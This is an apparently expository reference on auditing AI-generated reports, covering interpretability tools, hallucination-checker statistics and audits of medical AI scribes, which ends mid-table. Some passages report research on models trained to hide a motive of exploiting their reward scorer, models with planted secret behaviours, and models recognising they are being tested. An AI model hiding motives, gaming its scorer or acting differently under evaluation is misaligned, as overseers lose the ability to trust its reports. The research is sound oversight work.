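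The autoencoder with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more plausible and the normal autoencoder's claims much less plausible. Lek and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that two autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well even when their claims differ greatly in plausibility.

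The researchers suggest two explanations. A few true fragments may carry most of the information, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when everything else was false. In a side experiment, an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false statements may have varied with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor learned what each kind of falsehood stood for.

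In a more encouraging test, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that is the same in every description takes up space and gives no information about the activation. Training therefore seems to remove biases that are useless for reconstruction, but a falsehood that helps identify the activation can survive.

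The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard configuration. Its normal autoencoder was right far less often than the one for Opus 4.6, although different judges graded the two. Yet the Opus tool had a lower FVE, 0.61, so ranking the two by FVE would have put the less accurate one first. Nobody deliberately starts a working tool from false summaries, and the experiment doesn't measure how many of a working tool's claims about Claude's reasoning are false, but it does show that a good FVE would not reveal false claims.

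*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the obvious remedy, a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and its likely continuation and penalised false ones. Applying the reward briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere, but applying it throughout made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary tool wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the tool rewarded throughout training mentioned only a "likely university setting". The vague description has a lower rate of unsupported claims but tells the reader less.

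The judge gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. A tool can therefore become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about what the model believes.

### Indirect tests of claims about the model's state

To check claims about beliefs and plans, researchers change something that should affect the model's state and see whether the descriptions change to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and generated a description at each one. They counted the model as aware during a response if a grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions.

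| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Over 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, against 2 of 50 real coding sessions |
| Add or subtract an internal signal associated with being in a test | Awareness rises or falls | It moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

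On seven of the ten tests with rates over 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The grader flagged two coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model believes it is in a test. A response counts as a hit if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, which magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of responses. The low rates on real use suggest that it errs much less often than that. The method also found less awareness than the model openly expressed on a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, partly because 50 tokens covered little of each long response.

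Two of the three changes also alter the prompt's text, so a tool that only recognised the style of test questions would still find more "awareness" in tests than in real use, and less after a realistic rewrite. The grader was meant to exclude descriptions that only identified the format, but these are hard to distinguish from descriptions of awareness. Adding the internal signal avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. However, it shows only that the tool can detect a signal the researchers inserted, and the model may represent a naturally occurring suspicion differently.

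Another approach edits the description and uses the edited version to change the model's behaviour. In the rhyming example from the start of this reference, the description suggested that Claude was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

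A second experiment is some evidence against the possibility that the edit simply made Claude more likely to write words that appeared in it. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering in the same way produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

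Successful steering is limited evidence that the original description was right. The researchers calculate the change from two pieces of text, so steering might work even if the description was wrong, as long as the reconstructor can turn words into effective changes to an activation. An auditor could test this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If that changes the rhyme just as well, the experiment is weak evidence of what Claude was planning.

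Descriptions are more convincing when a separate method corroborates the hypotheses they suggest. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The word "vodka" in the prompt seemed a possible cause of the Russian answer, but Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. In the rigged-calculator case, they confirmed the tool's account by tracing internal signals, as described earlier.

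Researchers can also train a model to hide a motive and measure whether the tools help an auditor find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this motive. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it didn't. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. Autoencoders for a later layer described some of the odd behaviours but never mentioned the scoring system, so a report that doesn't mention a motive is not evidence that the model lacks one.

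The tools have been less helpful with ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues, who built the CHIVE system, gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to an autoencoder or two other tools for reading activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the concept and the behaviour, but explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. A description can therefore correctly report that a concept is present without explaining the verdict. To explain the verdict, the auditor has to change the input, as in the tests in the previous section.

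### Activation oracles

An autoencoder's training determines what its descriptions include, whereas an activation oracle answers an auditor's question about an activation, such as whether the model represents the user as a child. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activation.

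The researchers then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one game, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read the model's internals. On another task, with secret instructions in encoded text, it scored 59% against 52%. Because the researchers knew the secrets, they could mark each answer right or wrong, which is impossible in most real audits.

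Questions make an audit more focused, but an oracle may base its answer on the question instead of the activations. For example, if an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" may be plausible from the question alone. An autoencoder's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted their scores by as much as 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

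In tests on safety tasks cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that researchers got little out of the oracles on such tasks and found it very difficult to evaluate how well they worked. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to address hallucination and vagueness, which made the oracles noticeably easier to use but only marginally more capable. Bauer and colleagues also warn about "text inversion", where an oracle may recover the original text from the activation and answer from that. Its answer could then be correct without revealing anything about the model's own beliefs.

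Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, unless the auditor has shown that the oracle can answer "yes" when the concept is present.

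Limiting the oracle to fixed answer choices makes these problems easier to measure. To find out whether a model believed it was in a test, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed. Averaging the two results reduces the effect of any preference for the last option. An auditor can also reword the question and ask it about activations from unrelated texts. If the oracle still gives the same answer, the answer probably comes from the question rather than the activations. Repeating the question and keeping only answers that agree can remove some hallucinations, but not those caused by a consistent bias.

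### Task-specific self-reports

The remaining approach gets a model to describe its own behaviour. It is mainly useful after fine-tuning, because this further training may have given the model a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. For example, the model might give dangerous advice only when someone mentions fish.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each model they audit. The average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts gives a direction that should represent the behaviour it learned in fine-tuning. They train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" A second part of the training keeps the answers in coherent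 English, so that a model that habitually switches to French describes the habit instead of answering in French.

They compared this method with Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and applies it to new ones. The test covered seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one without. Each method produced 500 answers per version.

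| | Introspection Adapters | Task-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one correct answer in five | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that described a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

Kutsyk and Zieliński call a wrong answer hallucinated if it claims a distinctive behaviour that doesn't match the planted one. They separate these answers from harmless statements that any assistant might make, such as that its knowledge has a cutoff date. This distinction is useful because a hallucinated answer can lead an auditor to investigate a behaviour the model doesn't have. For two of the planted behaviours, at least 99% of the earlier method's answers were hallucinations.

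The fall from 0.59 to 0.29 is based on an AI judge's labels. Independent raters' labels give a smaller reduction, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, so "roughly halved" somewhat overstates it. The success rate is also a lenient measure for both methods, because a prompt counts as a success if at least one of five answers is correct. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being correct, 67% of prompts would count as successes.

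A self-report might simply repeat the adapter's fine-tuning data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for a model at five stages of learning to answer in French after a trigger word. At most 8% of prompts produced a correct report before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and more than 50% did afterwards. This suggests that the reports depend on what the model has learned, although the test covered only one behaviour.

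The method needs access to the fine-tuning data, so it can't help an outside auditor who has only the finished model. But its reports are easier to verify than claims about a passing thought, because they describe behaviour that an auditor can try to trigger. For example, if the report is that the model gives dangerous advice about fish, an auditor can ask the model for fish recipes, and for other recipes as a control.

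## Measuring the checker's errors and calculating the hallucination rate

Every checker misses some unsupported claims and flags some supported ones, so the share of claims it flags can't be used directly as the hallucination rate. An auditor has to measure the checker's sensitivity (the share of unsupported claims it flags) and its specificity (the share of supported claims it passes). The auditor can then correct the flagged share and estimate how reliable the result is.

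### Validating the checker

Dubois and colleagues describe validation as four steps: run the checker, draw a stratified sample from its results, have people label the sample, and compare their labels with the checker's results. To stratify the sample, the auditor draws separately from groups such as flagged claims, unflagged claims and claims on which the checker had low confidence. The unflagged group is essential because a sample of only flagged claims can't reveal errors the checker missed.

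The auditor has to undo the stratification before calculating anything. Suppose a checker has judged 1,000 claims from earlier reports and flagged 120. People label all the flagged claims and a random tenth of the rest. (These numbers are invented, like all those in this section that have no named source.)

| Group | Claims | Labelled | Unsupported in the sample | Estimated unsupported in the group |
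|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 75 | 75 |
| Unflagged | 880 | 88 | 2 | 20 |

The checker flagged 75 of the 77 unsupported claims in the sample. Each unflagged claim in the sample represents ten, so the checker probably missed about 20 unsupported claims in total. Its sensitivity is therefore 75/95, or 79%, compared with 97% if the claims are not weighted. Its specificity, calculated with the same weighting, is 860/905, or 95%.

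The 79% figure depends heavily on two claims. If the sample had happened to contain four missed errors instead of two, the estimate would have been 65%.

Dubois and colleagues think one careful person can label objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but they recommend several people for subjective ones. Ideally, the labellers don't see the checker's output or know what the researchers hope to find. The auditor should report how well the labellers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike Cohen's kappa, can handle more than two people. If agreement is low, the auditor should revise the judging rule before measuring anyone's sensitivity.

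In the guide's worked example, the refusal scanner matched human labels on 99.0% of 400 samples when choosing among four grades. That figure is hard to rely on, partly because a single researcher supplied the labels. The guide also gives the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which one produced the score. In addition, the team rewrote a definition after seeing the errors and then retested the scanner on the same validation set, which tends to inflate the revised version's score. A fresh set of logs would have been a better test.

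The guide advises revalidating the whole setup whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of record changes. It leaves open how large a validation set should be.

### Planted errors

If about 9% of claims are unsupported, an auditor has to label more than 1,000 to find 100 unsupported ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) argues for planting errors instead because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different for each model and expensive to label. The auditor changes some supported claims in known ways, mixes them with untouched claims and counts how many the checker flags.

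In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) took security teams' reports about network alerts, chose ones that both analysts and a language model had rated highly, and damaged them, mostly by hand. For example, they kept a report's conclusion but removed the assumptions behind it, or the explanation of how the logs led to it. Their system, MESSALA, gives a language model a checklist based on published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. The model makes one broad judgement and one detailed one, then combines them. The comparison system makes only the broad judgement.

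| System | Defect clearly identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESSALA | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Broad judgement only | 16 | 15 | 13 |

The paper's headline detection rate for MESSALA, 86.4% of the defects, includes partial hits. MESSALA clearly identified 66%, compared with 36% for the simpler system. Okada and colleagues don't report how often either system criticised sound passages in this test, so the results measure sensitivity but not specificity. The missing information matters because a practitioner in a separate part of the study complained that MESSALA overemphasised minor issues. The defects were also gaps in reasoning and context rather than false statements, so I would not use these figures to estimate how well a language model detects hallucinated claims.

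Planted errors should resemble real ones. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in human-written reviews of scientific papers. They first matched each type of error to sentences where it could plausibly occur, so that a changed number went into a sentence about results and not one about writing style. A language model then rewrote the sentence, and a further check discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning. A detector trained on these errors did almost as well on errors written by two other models, which suggests that it had not just learned one model's style.

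*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple measure of text similarity scored near-perfectly on widely used hallucination benchmarks because the way they were built left clues to the answers. Without those clues, most established detection methods performed near chance. An auditor can look for such clues by testing whether a program can pick out the planted claims without seeing the source record. If it can, the checker's measured sensitivity is probably too high.

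### How accurate current checkers are

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that hallucination benchmarks vary in where their errors come from, which types of error they include, and whether they label words, sentences or whole answers, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

In Lin and colleagues' results, error rates depended heavily on whether the checker judged single sentences or whole reviews. When GPT-5.2 judged single sentences, it found 73% of the planted errors, and 70% of its flags were correct. When it judged whole reviews, about half of which contained an error, it flagged 89% of those that did, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Four specialised checkers performed close to chance on whole reviews.

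The same study includes a rare test on natural errors. Two experts checked 1,161 real reviews against the papers and found 20 that contained a hallucination by the human reviewer.

| Checker | Found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
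| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has a high specificity of 99.7%, but its sensitivity is much less certain, because finding 17 of 20 errors is compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 95%. The trained Qwen model found all 20 errors, but a person would have to read 272 flagged reviews to confirm them, so only 7% of its flags were right. On planted errors from the same conference, 87% were right. Most of the drop comes from the rarity of natural errors, since even a modest false-alarm rate then produces far more false flags than there are errors to find.

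Sensitivity also depends on the type of error. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a checker that compares an agent's claims with signed records of its tool calls. The checker detected 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that something was absent, but only 82.3% of inferences presented as fact and 78.4% of invented sources. A checker's overall sensitivity would therefore fall if a component began to make more of the errors that are harder to detect, even if the checker stayed the same.

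### Errors in the human labels

Validation treats human labels as correct, but they are often wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used four language models to judge them. They then re-examined 344 claims where a model's verdict differed from the human label and its argument looked reasonable. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. At least 6.7% of the whole collection was therefore mislabelled and 9.1% was ambiguous. A common cause of ambiguity was missing context, such as when a claim gives a person's full name but the document doesn't.

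Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 76.0 to 86.0. The specialised checker MiniCheck rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but dropped from second place to fifth. The procedure may favour general-purpose language models somewhat, because it could correct only labels that one of four such models had disputed. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but some closely related models stayed in.

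Experts also do badly when the material is hard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the others. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of those. They were checking claims against the scientific literature, which is harder than checking against a fixed source record.

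Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels. This seems to conflict with the advice to keep labellers from seeing the checker's output. A reasonable compromise is to collect the labels blind, then show the labellers the evidence wherever they and the checker disagree, and publish the results from both stages. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that the labellers and the checker share, so the auditor should also re-examine some cases where they agree.

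### Known biases of language-model judges

Dubois and colleagues warn that language-model judges can prefer longer outputs and sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Checking claims one at a time avoids the order effects that Gupta found when GPT-4o compared pairs of explanations. The checker could still favour its own outputs or those of similar models, so it should come from a different developer than the component.

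These biases vary between datasets, so the guide recommends using a statistical model to measure them on the data at hand. The auditor can fit a model that predicts the checker's verdict from the human label, the length of the claim and whether the checker and the component are related. If length still affects the verdict after accounting for the human label, the checker has a length bias. The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page lists two frameworks from 2025 for this. One assesses automated judges while also answering the main research question, and the other, HiBayES, handles data with several levels, such as claims within reports.

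### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose an audit covers 40 reports with ten claims each. The checker flags 48 of the 400 claims, or 12%. In validation on other reports, the checker had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

Let r be the true unsupported-claim rate. The flags consist of unsupported claims that the checker caught and supported claims that it wrongly rejected:

flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

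Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for diagnostic tests:

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

r = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 = 9.3%

About 37 of the 400 claims are unsupported. The checker caught about 30 of them, missed seven and wrongly flagged 18 supported claims.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the raw share is an unbiased estimate in general only if the judge is perfect. With these error rates, the raw share is too high when fewer than 20% of claims are unsupported and too low when more than 20% are. If the true rate were 40%, the checker would flag only 35% of claims.

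The corrected rate is very sensitive to the checker's specificity. If the true specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 5.6%. With a specificity of 0.88, the rate would be zero, because false alarms would account for all 48 flags.

The correction can also fail. If the checker had flagged only 4% of the claims, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean that the specificity was wrong for these reports or that chance produced unusually few flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, so no reweighting could recover the true rate. The paper also calculates that if a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 flags 10% of cases, the true rate is 29–56%, depending on the assumptions.

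### When measured error rates carry over

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works when the validation set and the audited reports have different shares of errors. Auditors can therefore plant errors in the validation set, even if errors then make up half of it. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, adds the average gap between human and machine labels in the validation set to the machine's result. In the paper's simulations, this method became biased when the two sets had different shares of errors.

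The correction relies on the strong assumption that the checker has the same sensitivity and specificity on the validation set as on the audited reports. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automated checkers misestimate factual accuracy by different amounts for different systems. A checker's error rates measured on one component's reports may therefore be wrong for another's. The safest validation set uses reports from the component under audit, with planted errors in roughly the same mix as the component's natural errors.

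### Clustering and the margin of error

Ten claims from one report tell the auditor less than ten claims from different reports, because errors tend to come together. A component that misreads a log's first message may repeat the mistake in several claims. The usual adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (claims per report − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how alike claims from the same report are. If it is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 400 claims carry as much information as about 211 independent ones. Taking four claims from each of 100 reports instead would reduce the design effect to 1.3.

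The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the uncertainty of the corrected rate on the assumption that the validation and audit samples are independent. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines three sources of variance, here rewritten for unsupported claims and with the design effect added:

variance of r = [design effect × f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

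Here f is the flagged share of n audited claims, se and sp are the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the validation set. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Suppose the validation set has 200 supported and 100 unsupported claims.

| What the interval allows for | 95% interval around 9.3% |
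|---|---|
| Chance in drawing 400 independent claims | 5.1–13.6% |
| Clustering as well | 3.5–15.2% |
| Clustering and uncertain error rates | 2.4–16.3% |

Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly to improve it for small samples. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw share almost never did, except at a few rates.

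Specificity contributes about 14 times as much variance as sensitivity in this example, because most of the claims are supported. The validation set should therefore contain more supported claims than unsupported ones. Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives a ratio of nearly four to one here.

Having people read all 48 flagged claims is more effective. If they confirm 30, the false alarms are removed and the estimate becomes 30/400 ÷ 0.80 = 9.4%, with an interval of 4.8–13.9%. This narrows the interval by about a third, provided that the readers judge the claims correctly.

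The audit may not need an automated checker. If people labelled 300 of the 400 claims directly, the margin would be about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for the checker validated on 300 labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same labels for direct evaluation. On an easier benchmark, a judge was accurate enough. A checker makes more sense when one validation set can serve many audits, or when someone needs a list of suspect claims in every report.

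### From claims to whole reports

Readers usually want to know how many reports contain an error. If each claim independently had a 9.3% chance of being unsupported, a ten-claim report would have no unsupported claims with probability (1 − 0.093)¹⁰, or about 38%, so about 62% of such reports would contain at least one.

Clustering lowers this figure because the same number of errors falls in fewer reports. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of clustered errors, a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same report gives about 49%. The claim rate alone is consistent with anywhere from 9.3% of reports being affected, if every claim in those reports is wrong, to 93%, if no report has more than one error. The auditor should therefore count the affected reports directly.

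People need to confirm the checker's flags before using them for that count, because false alarms add up over the claims in a report. Even then, the count will leave out reports in which the checker missed every error.

### What zero errors in 300 claims proves

If careful readers check 300 independent claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 1.0%. Dividing three by the number of claims approximates this limit.

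The result therefore supports only the claim "below 1%, with 95% confidence". At a rate of 1%, nearly 10% of reports with ten claims would contain at least one error if errors were independent. With a design effect of 1.9, the upper limit rises to about 1.9%. If the readers also catch only 80% of errors, it rises to about 2.4%.

An automated checker with a specificity of 0.95 should wrongly flag about 15 of 300 supported claims. If it flags none, it probably isn't working as it did in validation, and the auditor should insert a few deliberate errors and run the checker again.

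### Severity weights and a release rule

A wrong message number and a false accusation of deception each count as one unsupported claim, but an audit can weight them by severity. Suppose the 30 confirmed errors include 20 minor errors, eight serious ones that could change a reader's decision and two critical ones that could cause grave harm. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the score is 20 + 40 + 50 = 110, or 27.5 per 100 claims. A component with 45 minor errors in 400 claims would score 11.3 per 100, despite making more mistakes.

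The weights are value judgements, so the organisation should set them before the audit, and the auditor should publish the counts beside the score so that readers can apply their own weights. The score leaves out errors that the checker missed, which may be more serious than the ones it found. Planting errors at each level of severity would help show whether this is likely.

A release rule states in advance what result would allow the component into use. A reasonable one for a component whose reports affect individual decisions might have three conditions:

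1. Nobody has confirmed a critical unsupported claim.
2. The upper end of the 95% interval for the unsupported-claim rate is below 5%.
3. Coverage of the required facts is at least 90%.

The invented component fails the first two. Using the upper end of the interval prevents an organisation from passing by running a tiny audit, but it also requires a good checker. For a component with a true rate of 2%, with the 200 supported validation claims above and no human review of flags, the upper end would typically be around 6%, however many claims the auditor checked. If people reviewed the flags, checking 400 claims would bring it down to about 4%.

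No practical audit can rule out rare critical errors. Even if an audit of 300 claims finds none, a component that writes 1,000 ten-claim reports a month could be making up to 100 critical errors a month. Where an error would be critical, as in an accusation against a named person, the rule should require someone to check the claim against the source record before anyone acts on it.

### What an audit must publish

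Someone who did not take part should be able to recalculate the rate and judge whether it applies to their own use. For that, an audit has to give:

- how the auditor chose the reports, split them into claims and decided which statements to leave out
- the numbers of reports, claims, flags, confirmed errors and disputed claims
- the checker's exact model, prompt and judging rule, and the date of its last validation
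- the validation counts behind the sensitivity and specificity, by type of error, with planted and natural errors kept apart
- how many people labelled the claims, what they could see and how well they agreed
- the raw and corrected rates, with an interval that allows for clustering and for uncertainty in the checker's error rates
- the share of reports with at least one confirmed error
- coverage, with the list of required facts and who wrote it
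- the number of errors at each level of severity, the weights and the release rule, with the date on which the organisation set them
- the failed claims and the relevant parts of the source record, unless confidentiality prevents it

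## Audits of report-writing systems in use

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, so its source record is the conversation. Three reports describe different kinds of audits of scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the tests the province ran before approving vendors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial products. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians at the University of California, Davis judge draft notes for their own patients.

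| | Auditor General of Ontario | Fox and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Notes on two consultations from each of 20 vendors | 565 notes from three products | 356 of 7,545 drafts from one product |
| Source record | Two simulated recordings | Transcripts of 142 mock, simulated or scripted consultations | The physician's memory of the visit |
| Judges | Medical professionals from two health organisations | Language models, with two clinicians checking samples | The physician who saw the patient |
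| Errors counted | Invented, incorrect or missing information | Important errors that survived attempts to refute them | Inventions, omissions, wrongly included material and bias |
| What followed | Recommendations on procurement, one of which the agency partly rejected | Publication of the findings and the full method | Plans for long-term monitoring as the hospital system expanded its use of scribes |

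### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every vendor that bid the same two recordings. The vendors ran the recordings through their products and sent back the notes, which medical professionals compared with the conversations. The auditor's staff later reviewed the medical professionals' comments on the 20 approved vendors.

All 20 products made at least one error. Nine invented information, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. A chart in the audit gives only the six, so readers could take the omission rate to be either 30% or 85%, depending on which page they read.

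These are shares of vendors, so they are a poor measure of how often a scribe makes an error. A product that invented one blood test counts the same as one that invented ten. All the products also processed the same two conversations, so a single easily missed detail could have caused most of them to make the same error. The results may also overstate how well the products perform, because the vendors produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditor points out that they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

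Accuracy hardly affected which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of 530 points (4%), compared with 159 points for having a presence in Ontario. Vendors needed 371 points overall, but no criterion had a minimum score, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to the minimum scores but rejected the extra weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together were appropriate. This defence is weak because vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they complied.

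Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors occurred during testing, not in use with doctors, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. The test can't show how many errors reach patients' records. But the vendors won approval despite these errors, and the auditor, Shelley Spence, noted that about 5,000 Ontario doctors use scribes.

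Crawford also said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines called for doctors to review the notes, but the province did not require them to confirm in the software that they had. Officials added that nobody had reported harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is weak reassurance, because a doctor who misses an error would not know to report it.

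Ontario's choices may affect clinicians across Canada. A C.D. Howe Institute communiqué (2026) describes a national programme, built partly on Ontario's vendor list, that would fund scribe licences for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians.

### Errors in one note in three

Fox and colleagues' 142 consultations involved no real patients. Clinicians and actors had recorded 57 of them as mock UK primary care appointments, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, 30 of them with deliberate traps for a scribe. The products are real commercial ones, which the study keeps anonymous. The researchers counted errors in three stages:

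1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note in 12 passes, 11 for particular kinds of error and one for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model discarded the candidates it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if they defensibly could. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements, and 618 candidates survived.

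The surviving findings were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% interval 27.0–35.6%). Different passes could find the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Counting affected notes avoids this duplication.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, and the next largest concerned invented identities. One patient's name was inaudible and appeared in the note as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. During a telephone consultation, a clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but the note included a physical examination describing the rash. In another case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

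Some of these errors might not occur in a clinic where the scribe can read the patient's record. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the models had rejected real errors or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The sample contained no statements known to be correct, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

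The researchers measured how far the result depends on the checker by comparing four ways of judging the 1,295 candidate errors in about a fifth of the notes. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

| Checker and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
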